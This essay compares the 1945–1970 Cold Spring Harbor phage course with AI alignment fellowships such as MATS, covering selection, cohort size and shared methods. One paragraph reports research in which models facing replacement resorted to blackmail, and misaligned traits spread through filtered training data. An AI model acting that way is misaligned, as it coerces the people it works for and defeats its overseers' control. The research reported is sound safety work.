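# AI alignment fellowships and the Cold Spring Harbor phage course as builders of research cohorts

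## The phage course and the alignment fellowships

Every summer from 1945 to 1970, the Biological Laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, held a three-week course that taught scientists from other fields to experiment on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists credit the course with helping to found molecular biology, the study of heredity and cells at the level of molecules. In the 2020s several organisations began to run short programmes with a comparable ambition for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most are fellowships, in which a newcomer receives funding and does research under a mentor for some weeks or months. The course and the fellowships have both trained people in cohorts, groups that go through the programme together, and the organisers of both believed at the outset that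 their field had too few trained people.

### Phages and the people who took them up

A single phage is too small to see with an ordinary microscope, but its effects are visible to the naked eye. Bacteria spread over nutrient jelly in a laboratory dish grow into an even film. Where one phage lands, it and its descendants destroy the surrounding bacteria and leave a clear spot, called a plaque, so researchers can count phages by counting plaques. One phage infects a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later, according to *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the physicist Max Delbrück.

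Biologists of the early 1940s knew a good deal about how genes pass from parent to offspring, much of it from breeding fruit flies, but they did not know how genes copy themselves. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director, wrote in the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) that how living matter multiplies was one of the key problems of modern biology, and he placed phages among the simplest living organisms. A phage reproduces and its offspring resemble it, as with any organism, but it has so little other apparatus that biologists hoped they might be able to study the copying more directly.

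Delbrück came to phage research by accident. He was a German theoretical physicist who could not pursue a university career at home because his "political maturity" had not satisfied the Nazi authorities. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit-fly genetics, but he found the jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar by Emory Ellis, who worked on phages there, he went to ask Ellis about it, and Ellis showed him plaques. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, published by the National Academy of Sciences, quotes his recollection of a chance to do "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology".

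He joined a field with almost nobody in it. Martin Schlesinger and Macfarlane Burnet had done the best recent work, but Schlesinger had died in 1936, Burnet soon moved to another subject, and neither left pupils to carry on. Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year. Phage research had already produced good science but still came close to dying out for lack of successors, which is relevant to judging the value of a training course.

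Salvador Luria, a recent refugee from Italy who was working on phages in New York, met Delbrück at the end of 1940, and they spent part of the next summer experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor. Their best-known joint paper, from 1943, dealt with the old question of why a few bacteria survive a phage attack and start resistant colonies. Contact with the phage might make a small, constant fraction of the bacteria resistant, or a few might have mutated before the phage arrived. The two explanations looked very hard to tell apart, because the only way to find the resistant bacteria was to add the phage.

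According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), Luria's idea was to grow many cultures separately, each from a few sensitive bacteria, then add phage and compare the numbers of survivors. If contact with phage causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant, so the counts vary only through random sampling and their variance is about equal to their mean. If resistance instead comes from mutation, a mutant that appears ten generations before the test leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while one that appears in the last generation leaves a couple. A few cultures therefore have enormous counts, and the variance far exceeds the mean. Two weeks after Luria wrote to him, Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory. The experiments clearly supported mutation and gave geneticists their first real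 evidence that bacteria inherit through genes as higher organisms do.

The third member, Alfred Hershey, was a microbiologist at Washington University in St. Louis whose phage papers had interested the other two. Delbrück, by then teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, invited him to visit at the beginning of 1943. The three were the core of the phage group, an informal network of researchers who used phages to study heredity, and they shared the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, about as many recruits came to phage work from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences up to 1953. Some of the physicists had probably read Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, a short 1944 book that brought Delbrück's early ideas about genes to a wide audience.

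Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare one laboratory's results with another's. Delbrück then negotiated a "phage treaty", under which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7 (the T phages), which all infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

### The course at Cold Spring Harbor

The treaty applied to only a few researchers. In its notice of the first course, the laboratory explained that it was teaching phage techniques because the number of investigators who knew them well was "exceedingly limited". The course ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Delbrück and two assistants taught six students, who alternated half-days of experiments with half-days of working through the results. The Long Island Biological Association recorded that several students stayed on for a larger part of the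 summer to do small research projects of their own.

Demerec, who directed the laboratory from 1941 to 1960, made this possible. He was a classical geneticist who had himself given up fruit flies for bacteria and their phages. He had little money to offer. The whole laboratory spent $23,952.64 in 1945, and a shortage of labour and food rationing helped to keep its dining room shut that summer. But he could offer bench space and a place where biologists already gathered in the summer, including Delbrück, who had been coming since 1941.

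Delbrück was the principal instructor for only the first three years. Others continued the course without a break until it had run 26 times, from 1945 to 1970 (Susman, 1995, *The Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course (1945-1970)*). In the mid-1970s, after biologists had learned to clone genes, the laboratory redesigned the course. Johnston explains in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that its descendant is now called Advanced Bacterial Genetics.

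The course has a very high reputation, though much of the praise comes from people connected to it. Pollock (2004), introducing the laboratory's own oral history collection in *Talking Science*, wrote that the course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics through the 1950s. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the course and its successors with carrying new experimental methods into laboratories around the world and with "spinning off" molecular biology as a field. Johnston lists Maloy among the scientists who helped develop the course. Their testimony is good evidence of what insiders think the course did, but it cannot show how much of molecular biology would have developed without it, since Delbrück, Luria and Hershey were already working together before the first student arrived.

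### Alignment research and its fellowships

Engineers train modern AI models on large amounts of text and on feedback instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They then have to find out what a model learned, which may differ from what they wanted. Alignment researchers study how this goes wrong and how to detect or prevent it. Two projects by fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrate this work. In the first, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send email and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. In the second, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, but only when both shared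 the same base model. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even after researchers rigorously filter the data.

People in the field often use "AI safety" as a broader term that also covers security and policy, and several of the programmes admit newcomers to those areas as well.

MATS, a nonprofit whose name once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, held its first full-scale programme in 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports that 31 fellows spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley, California. MATS now works from Berkeley and London. In 2026 it added an autumn cohort, making three a year, so older descriptions of it as a summer programme are out of date. Each fellow joins a stream, a group that works with one mentor or one team of mentors, and MATS sorts the streams into seven tracks that range from empirical research to biosecurity. Many mentors work at the large AI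 companies, and others work at independent organisations such as Redwood Research. After the main phase, fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so some may spend over a year in the programme. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, about 80% of recent applicants obtained the extension.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is part of a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Each project is meant to produce something public, usually a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

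The PIBBSS Fellowship, which began in 2022, takes mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy, and pairs them with mentors in alignment. The abbreviation stands for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and the fellowship has kept it although its parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Two of the organisers, Nora and Dusan, gave their reasons for this approach in *Retrospective*, after the 2023 programme. They believed that many disciplines outside computer science had useful methods to contribute, and they knew of no other programme that gave people from those disciplines a way into technical safety research. Of all the fellowships, this one most resembles Delbrück's own career, in which a trained scientist changed subject and brought his tools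 with him.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught bootcamp, so it falls outside the definition of a fellowship. Participants work in pairs through set programming exercises and finish with a one-week project. ARENA held its seventh, eighth and ninth runs in 2026, and some of its alumni have gone on to MATS.

| Programme | Main phase | Latest or next run, as of December 2026 | Support for participants |
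|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | 19 January to 10 April 2027, Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, computing budget |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | January 2027 | Stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | About 3 months | November 2026 to February 2027, Cape Town | $3,000 a month, housing, workday meals, return flight |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | 5 October to 6 November 2026, London | No stipend; housing, food and travel |

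The phage course was much closer in format to ARENA than to MATS. Its students came for a few weeks, all did the same experiments, and learned established techniques. A MATS or Anthropic fellow starts where the 1945 course ended and spends several months on a research project with a mentor. The whole summer of 1945 combined teaching with small projects afterwards, so its nearest present-day equivalent is probably ARENA followed by a fellowship, rather than MATS alone.

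### Why alignment researchers look to older sciences

Many people in alignment describe their field as preparadigmatic. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who used "paradigm" to mean the body of theory, method and example that a mature science works within. *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* cites a standard account in which a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools to solve them. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field do not yet agree on problems, methods and examples of good work. However, according to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, they do broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm, but have no common concepts for dealing with them.

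One speaker in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarked that most people who use the term "paradigm" do not seem to have read Kuhn, and that nobody had shared a precise model of what it meant. The same speaker no longer thought of a paradigm as the goal, and now preferred a field that could build one, see it fail and build another.

Still, the label "preparadigmatic" explains the interest in history, because researchers who cannot take their methods from an established practice have reason to ask how other sciences got theirs. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to MATS under an earlier name, argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science because the field is preparadigmatic.

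Phage research is a tempting case for such people because it does look like a field leaving the preparadigmatic stage. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who collaborated with the group early on, remembered Delbrück's first phage papers as a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". A few years later, phage workers had common strains and a course that taught common methods. But they brought their main question from genetics, a science with some 35 years of fruit-fly work behind it, and they could tell when an experiment had answered part of it. Alignment researchers can borrow tools from machine learning in much the same way, but machine learning does not define what would count as having aligned a system. Maloy also uses Kuhn to describe the course, but he means a scientific revolution, in which one paradigm replaces another, and alignment has no paradigm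 to replace.

The phage course is best known for three outcomes that could also be looked for in the fellowships: a shared toolkit of methods that people in different laboratories can use, broad agreement on what makes a result believable, and a peer network that survives after the programme ends. No published work appears to compare the phage course with the alignment fellowships on these or any other points. Maloy comes closest, but he follows the course only as far as its successors at Cold Spring Harbor.

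## Choosing participants and setting the size of a cohort

All three outcomes depend on who takes part. To recruit the first phage students, Delbrück and the laboratory mailed an outline of the course to people who might be interested and warned them of a short admission test. Six students enrolled.

### The first phage students

The Long Island Biological Association printed the students' names and posts. One student, Stuart Mudd, was professor of bacteriology at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school and sat on the laboratory's board. Rollin Hotchkiss of the Rockefeller Institute and Herman Kalckar of New York City's Public Health Research Institute already had their own research, and each gave one of the laboratory's weekly lectures while taking the course. Martha Baylor, a research associate, and Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student, came from the same chemistry department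 in Illinois. Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson came from Iceland on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship.

Twelve people took the course in 1946 and fifteen in 1947, and it was full both times. The 1947 group included Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and Albert Schatz, a co-discoverer of the antibiotic streptomycin. Counting from the lists for the three years, 21 of the 33 students had doctorates, and the rest were mostly graduate students and research assistants. More than 400 people took the course over its 26 years, or about 15 a year, the size of the 1947 class.

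Recruiting people who had laboratories helped the methods spread. A professor who learned to count plaques in July could start phage work in the autumn with his own benches, assistants and students, while a graduate student had to return to a supervisor's project. Some also brought colleagues. In 1946 Seymour Cohen of Pennsylvania took the course with Catherine Fowler, a research assistant in his department, and they stayed on to study how a chemical interrupts the growth of phages. Three biochemists, all professors, came from the University of Chicago that year. Pennsylvania sent five people in three years, including a 1947 student from bacteriology, Mudd's own field.

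Mark Adams, an associate professor of bacteriology at New York University, took the course in 1946 and stayed to work on T5, which he found needs calcium to grow. A year later, according to the Long Island Biological Association, he was teaching the course with Delbrück and had brought an assistant from his own university. He could do this so soon because he already knew how to teach and run a laboratory and lacked only the phage techniques. The drawback of recruiting experienced scientists is that they have a subject to go back to, and not all of the students went on to work with phages.

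### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

MATS chooses from a far larger pool. The figures for summer 2026 come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026 to help design the autumn selection. The analyses are unsigned, but whoever wrote them had access to MATS's application records and mentor ratings, and gives recommendations in the first person. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the analyses, cites a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so Claude probably did some of the work.

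The counts deserve more trust than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. For example, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* says the compute infrastructure track had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but its table shows lower rates for that track at every stage.

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its Summer 2026 cohort. Before that, the streams did most of the reviewing. The new process had three stages.

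1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed, or 90%.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. MATS planned to send about 600 of the highest scorers on to mentors.
3. Applicants chose particular streams, and mentors reviewed them. Mentors gave 519 people a work test, an interview or some other serious look, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 of those and placed the other 63 on a waiting list.

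MATS's summary rounds the result to about 120 offers from about 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%, but the exact counts give 5.7%. The second stage let 804 people through to the mentors, more than planned. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains part of the excess. Fourteen people advanced because they had scored in the top 10% on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, and another 133 because the language model had recommended them to particular streams.

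MATS has since changed the process. For winter 2027, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants chose tracks in one stage and streams in the next. Applicants and streams then ranked each other, and a matching process used both rankings to produce a single offer. Applicants may not use a language model to write their application unless a form or test allows it. In summer 2026, MATS used a language model for the first reading of applications.

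### The scoring formula

For the empirical track, which drew 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants, MATS combined the scores from the second stage into a composite between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Before including research skills in the formula, MATS multiplies them by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

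A hypothetical physicist with an excellent research record who has trained few neural networks might score 4 for research skills, 1 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.9. If MATS judges her experience distant, it multiplies her research score by 0.60, which lowers it to 2.4, and her composite is 0.50 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 1.9 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.3. If her experience were directly relevant, her composite would be 3.1. The empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so the multiplier alone moves her from well above that average to slightly below it.

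A physicist whose experience is far from alignment resembles many of the people who took up phage research. Giving less weight to such experience makes sense when a fellow has twelve weeks to produce research. The phage course had no need to do this because it could teach newcomers like Leo Szilard the techniques from the beginning. PIBBSS partly offsets the disadvantage to such applicants by looking for researchers from other disciplines.

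MATS chose the weights in its scoring formula by judgement. Its paper *Are the composite weights right?* checked them against mentors' decisions on 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors had ranked. The weights that best predicted those decisions gave research skills 0.57 of the total, raised mathematics from 0.07 to 0.23 and cut machine-learning engineering from 0.175 to zero. The refitted weights would have improved the formula only slightly. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the original formula scores the ranked one higher 67% of the time and the refitted formula 71%, with wide margins of error. Guessing would give 50%. Mentors' preferences also vary by field. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, favour mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control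 and oversight of models favour software engineering and soft skills.

Mentors who rank applicants can only guess who will do good research. MATS compared applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows, and found that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. CodeSignal scores predicted admission well in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with later ratings. Some of that weakness is to be expected, because a programme that admits mostly high scorers has little difference in scores to compare with later ratings. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to do so on all of them. Even so, MATS could learn fairly little from applications about how fellows would do.

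Working with someone may be more informative. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, selects his own fellows in parallel with MATS, and 23 of his trainees also went through the central process. The composite ruled out 14 of them, yet 8 of those 14 ended up on a mentor's ranked list, possibly Nanda's own. He may have seen something in them that the rubric missed, or he may want different things in a fellow. The numbers are too small to show which explanation is right, but they are a reason for a large programme to keep a route open for people a mentor already knows.

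Rejected applicants have some reason to try again. About 26% of the summer 2026 pool had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of these applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People with little to add to their last application may not reapply, so the gap does not prove that reapplying improves an applicant's chances.

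### Career stage

MATS does not appear to publish a breakdown of its current fellows by career stage. Around the time of its summer 2023 cohort, it put the share of postdoctoral researchers at about 10% and wanted it to rise. Later figures cover only applicants. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rises from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, then drops to 8% for that summer. The 8% is doubtful because the education shares for that cohort add up to only 75%. The commentary also wrongly describes the earlier rise as a slow decline. But even 28% is less than half the share among the first phage students, and there is no sign in these figures that many fellows arrive with laboratories or teams of their own.

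The MATS Residency, a new programme for experienced researchers, comes closer to the phage course in this respect. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months, at $155,000 to $285,000 depending on track, experience and location. One of its three tracks is for people established in other fields, including professors on sabbatical, who want to move into AI safety. The first residents start in early 2027. If some residents return to universities and set up groups there, the Residency could spread alignment methods as Adams and Cohen spread phage methods, though at a far higher cost per person.

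### Who pays

The phage course charged its students. The laboratory's accounts for 1945 include $120 in summer course tuition. If all of it came from the phage course, each student paid $20, or $350 to $400 at today's prices. The $120 may also include fees for other teaching, such as the laboratory's nature classes for local children. In 1946 the Long Island Biological Association took in $330 from summer courses and spent $122.62 on them. The income was at most $27.50 for each phage student. Three weeks away from work was probably a bigger obstacle than the fee, but most students had a post or a fellowship and could fit the course into a summer.

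In an oral history interview for the University of Utah, Karl Gordon Lark (2015) recalled that he was 18 and had been studying in Chicago when Szilard urged him to take the course, apparently in 1949. He wrote to Demerec asking for work to cover his tuition and keep. Demerec had no job to give him but passed the letter to Adams, who hired him. Accounts differ on whether the job was washing dishes for the course or working as Adams's laboratory technician for the summer. Lark's parents lent him the air fare. He was by far the youngest student, and in the interview he was still grateful that Adams had paired him with Joe Bertani, an older scientist.

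Two former students had got him there. Szilard sent him, and Adams found the money. Established scientists could therefore help the course by recruiting students as well as by using its methods. But this depended on a teenager happening to know Szilard. An equally able student elsewhere might never have heard of the course, or might have given up after learning that there were no jobs.

MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month for winter 2027, or $19,200 over the twelve weeks. It also provides a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on others. According to MATS, fellows in the summer 2026 cohort received less, with a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the whole programme. At the winter rate, stipends for 120 fellows would total about $2.3 million.

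A programme that wants people full-time for three months almost has to pay them a stipend, since few employers would continue to pay someone for that long. The stipend lets MATS consider people with no employer, savings or patron, and it has probably helped the applicant pool grow, from 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier to 2,210 in summer 2026. For an established researcher, time is likely to be a greater obstacle than money. MATS will sometimes accept 20 hours a week instead of 40 from an exceptionally strong candidate with other duties, which makes the fellowship a little more practical for someone who already runs a group.

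### Small cohorts and large ones

A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and the product n(n−1) counts every pair twice. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

| Cohort | Participants | Others for each to meet | Possible pairs | Days in the programme per other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage course, 1945 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 4.2 |
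| Phage course, 1946 | 12 | 11 | 66 | 1.9 |
| Phage course, 1947 | 15 | 14 | 105 | 1.5 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 120 | 119 | 7,140 | 0.7 |

The number of possible pairs exaggerates how much harder it is to meet everyone at MATS. MATS has 68 times as many possible pairs as the 1947 course, but each fellow has only 8.5 times as many people to meet and four times as long to meet them. Each fellow therefore has about half as much time per person, which would still be enough for a conversation with everyone.

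How participants spend their time probably matters more than how many there are. The phage students did the same experiments in the same building, so they inevitably saw one another work. When the course grew from six students to twelve in 1946, Delbrück had them work in pairs to save materials. The Long Island Biological Association recorded that this greatly benefited everyone, because several students were highly qualified bacteriologists and the pairs taught each other. The standard of work was much higher than in the first year. The change in students may account for most of that, but the growth evidently did no harm. MATS fellows, by contrast, mostly work on separate projects, in Berkeley or London, and can share an office for twelve weeks without having to understand one another's experiments.

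Large cohorts still produce useful contacts. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 24 of the 123 respondents cited professional connections as a way the programme had helped them, while 32 cited research or technical skill and 30 a stronger résumé. MATS warns that people who had done well were more likely to answer. The survey does not separate contacts with other fellows from contacts with mentors and staff, so it cannot show whether a cohort of 15 would have given respondents more contacts.

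One argument for large cohorts is that applications predict performance poorly. MATS cannot identify the best 15 of 2,200 applicants, so a larger intake gives it more chances of including people whose ability shows only once they start work. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 50% more people than MATS had places for. Large cohorts also let a programme train more people each year. With three cohorts of 120, MATS would take in 360 people a year, nearly as many as the phage course taught in 26 years.

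The number of available mentors limits the size of a cohort. The phage course had three teachers for six students in 1945, two for twelve in 1946 and four for fifteen in 1947. They could teach all the students together because the students were all doing the same work. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and each fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. To double the cohort, MATS would have to find another hundred researchers willing to commit that time or give each fellow less time with a mentor.

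A programme with enough mentors can reasonably admit a hundred people or more, but it would do well to divide them into groups of 12 to 15 who do some work together, at least for the first few weeks. In a cohort of 120 divided into eight groups of 15, only 840 of the 7,140 possible pairs (12%) would share a group, but the people in those pairs would have watched each other do research. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so many of its streams are probably too small to serve this purpose.

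## Teaching a shared set of methods

Before the 1945 phage course, the laboratory mailed prospective students an outline that listed every experiment. The course had nine laboratory half-days, on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, each followed by a half-day on the results. The Long Island Biological Association printed the plan in its annual report.

| Period | Laboratory work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grow a stock of phage and count it by plaques; find bacteria that resist it; isolate a new phage from faeces |
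| 2 | Watch bacteria burst under the microscope; move the resistant bacteria to fresh dishes |
| 3 | Inactivate phages with antisera; move the resistant bacteria again |
| 4 | Test the resistant bacteria against several phages; look for mutant phages that can infect them |
| 5 | One-step growth experiment, exploratory |
| 6 | Use antisera on phages already attached to bacteria; count plaques on a mixture of bacterial strains |
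| 7 | One-step growth experiment, precise |
| 8 | One-step growth experiment with several phages per bacterium |
| 9 | Infect bacteria with two kinds of phage at once |

Students repeatedly used what they had made or learned earlier in the course. The resistant bacteria from the first period were not ready for testing until the fourth. The course included the one-step growth experiment, which follows a single round of infection, three times. When students reached the precise version in the seventh period, they knew roughly when the bacteria would burst and could time their samples accordingly.

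### Counting phages

To make a stock, students added a little phage to a growing culture of bacteria. The cloudy liquid cleared once the phages had multiplied enough to burst nearly all the bacteria. Later it clouded again because a few resistant bacteria had survived and multiplied.

A stock can contain billions of phages per millilitre, far too many to count on one dish, so students diluted it first. One millilitre of stock in 99 of fluid makes a hundredfold dilution, and three such steps in a row make a millionfold one. They then put a measured volume on a dish with bacteria and waited for plaques. Suppose that 0.1 ml of the millionfold dilution produces 150 plaques. The stock then contains

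150 ÷ 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,500,000,000 phages per ml.

This is the plaque assay, and nearly everything else in the course depended on it. Choosing the dilution takes some judgement, because it determines how many plaques appear on the dish. Chance makes a count like this vary by about its square root, so a count of 150 is uncertain by about 12, or 8%, and a count of 15 by about 4, or 26%. With many thousands of plaques on a dish, they run together and can't be counted separately.

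The calculation assumes that one phage is enough to make a plaque. A student can check this by diluting tenfold again, which should cut the count to a tenth. In the summer of 1946 Delbrück and his assistant found that phage they had heavily irradiated with ultraviolet light failed this check. According to the Long Island Biological Association, counts from successive tenfold dilutions could differ by more than a hundredfold. The phage behaved as though it needed a second substance to make a plaque and dilution had reduced the concentration of both.

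The assay also relies on nearly every phage making a plaque, which depends on how the dish is prepared. Phyllis Margaretten, one of the 1945 students, stayed on to study a newly isolated phage that made no plaques on thinly poured dishes unless the jelly contained twice the standard amount of broth. Without salt, it made none at all. Someone who followed the usual recipe and poured the dish a little thin would have concluded that the sample contained no phage.

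### Telling phages apart

Different phages can leave similar plaques, so students learned to distinguish them with resistant bacteria and with antisera.

To find resistant bacteria, students put a very large number of bacteria on a dish with even more phages. Only resistant mutants survived to form colonies. The students moved these colonies to phage-free dishes twice to purify them, then tested them against other phages. A strain that resists one phage but not another works as a filter, because only the second phage can make plaques on it. On a mixture of two strains, a phage that kills only one leaves a cloudy plaque, and a phage that kills both leaves a clear one.

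Joseph Reynolds, an assistant on the 1945 course, used the method to select for resistance five times in succession and ended with bacteria that resisted all seven T phages. He called the strain B/4,3/2/5,1/7/6. Each slash marks a selection, and the number after it is the phage he used. A number after a comma is another phage that the new mutant also resisted. Before the last selection, the strain resisted every T phage except T6, so any of the seven that made a plaque on it had to be T6.

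An antiserum is blood serum from an animal injected with a particular phage. Its antibodies inactivate that phage and close relatives, which allowed students to sort phages into related groups. Antiserum does little to stop an infection already under way, so researchers could also use it to inactivate only the phages that had failed to attach to a bacterium.

### Following one round of infection

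Before measuring an infection, students had to know how many bacteria they had infected. Phages attach at random, so even when phages and bacteria are mixed in equal numbers, some bacteria get several phages and others get none. If there are N bacteria and an average of m phages attach per bacterium, each phage misses a given bacterium with probability 1 − 1/N. All mN phages miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^(mN), which is approximately e^(−m) for large N. When m is 1, e^(−1), or about 37%, of the bacteria remain uninfected.

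| Average phages per bacterium | Bacteria with none | With exactly one | With two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% |

An experimenter who wants single infections therefore uses far fewer phages than bacteria. At an average of 0.1 phages per bacterium, most bacteria remain uninfected, but 95% of the infected ones have exactly one phage.

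A one-step growth experiment then goes as follows.

1. Add phages to growing bacteria and give them a few minutes to attach.
2. Remove the unattached phages, for example with antiserum.
3. Dilute the culture heavily, so that newly released phages rarely meet another bacterium and start a second round.
4. Put samples on dishes every few minutes and count the plaques.

An infected bacterium that reaches the dish before it bursts makes a single plaque, however many phages are inside it, because they all come out in the same place. If it has already burst in the tube, each phage it released makes a separate plaque. The plaque count therefore stays flat at first, climbs steeply as the bacteria burst, and then levels off. The length of the flat stretch is the latent period, the time from infection to bursting. The final count divided by the initial count is the average yield per bacterium.

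A. H. Doermann, who had also assisted on the 1945 course, did this with T5 the following summer. He added 40 phages per bacterium because T5 attaches poorly. Even if only a tenth had attached, each bacterium would have received 4 on average, and fewer than 2% would have escaped infection. The yield stayed at about 1 per infected bacterium until 37 minutes, then reached 102 by 45 minutes and about 300 by 55 minutes. If every bacterium released 300 phages, the fraction f that had burst by 45 minutes satisfies 300f + (1 − f) = 102, so f is 0.34, or about a third.

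These figures were the control for a more ambitious experiment. Doermann wanted to know how phages multiply inside a bacterium, which the flat part of the curve does not show. A large enough dose of T6 can break bacteria open from outside, so he added T6 to bacteria already infected with T5. He then counted the T5 phages using a bacterial strain that resists T6, on which only T5 makes plaques. When he added T6 at 15 minutes, he never found more than 1.8 T5 phages per bacterium. At 20 minutes the maximum was 14, and at 25 minutes it was 74. He tentatively concluded that the bacteria contained few or no finished phages at 15 minutes but contained some by 30. Apart from breaking the bacteria open with T6, he used only techniques from the 1945 syllabus.

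Former students used the same measurements in their own research. Mark Adams discovered that T5 needs calcium when he compared its yields in different media. Each bacterium produced about 350 phages in broth, none in a simple chemical medium, and 50 to 100 in the same medium with calcium added. Seymour Cohen and Catherine Fowler used a chemical to interrupt the growth of T2, which normally takes 21 minutes to burst a bacterium. They added the chemical immediately after infection, at 6 minutes or at 12 minutes. After they lifted the block, the bacteria took a further 21, about 15 and about 9 minutes to burst, respectively. The times before and after the block added up to about 21 minutes in each case, so the infection had apparently paused and then resumed. Anyone who had done a one-step growth experiment could understand these results and had a good idea of how to repeat them.

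Students began the course by counting plaques, and in the ninth half-day laboratory period they reached a problem that Delbrück had not solved. He had found that when two different phages infect one bacterium, only one of them multiplies. To demonstrate this, an experimenter must be sure that most bacteria received both. With an average of 3 phages of each kind per bacterium, 95% of bacteria receive the first kind and 95% the second, so about 90% receive both. By 1945 Delbrück knew that closely related phages seemed to break the rule, and that summer he began to investigate why. A year later he and his assistant had evidence that related phages growing in the same bacterium exchange hereditary material.

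### Laboratory manuals

People who never took the course could learn the methods from a former student or, later, from a book. Maloy writes that published manuals with detailed protocols added to the influence of the phage course and its successors. A recent manual, *Experiments in Bacterial Genetics*, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press published in 2024, grew out of protocols from the Advanced Bacterial Genetics course. In the preface the editors thank the students, whose trial and error helped fine-tune the protocols.

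The inventor of a method is a poor judge of whether its instructions are complete, because they fill in missing steps from habit. Newcomers follow only the written steps, and if several pairs at neighbouring benches get no plaques, the instructor learns that the instructions need to specify how thickly to pour the agar. A course that runs every year can therefore produce better manuals than a researcher writing alone, and it also provides a steady supply of people who will use them.

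### ARENA's exercises

ARENA's curriculum, which is free online and has five chapters, is the closest thing alignment has to a common syllabus. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), a post on the technology company's blog, gives the number of exercise sets in each of the first four chapters. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote the fifth and described it in *New ARENA material* (2026).

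| Chapter | Exercise sets | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 6 | Building and training simple neural networks |
| Transformer interpretability | 12 | Building a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and studying its inner workings |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | Training models by reward, including reward based on human feedback |
| Evaluations | 5 | Designing tests of what models can and will do; building agents; controlling untrusted models |
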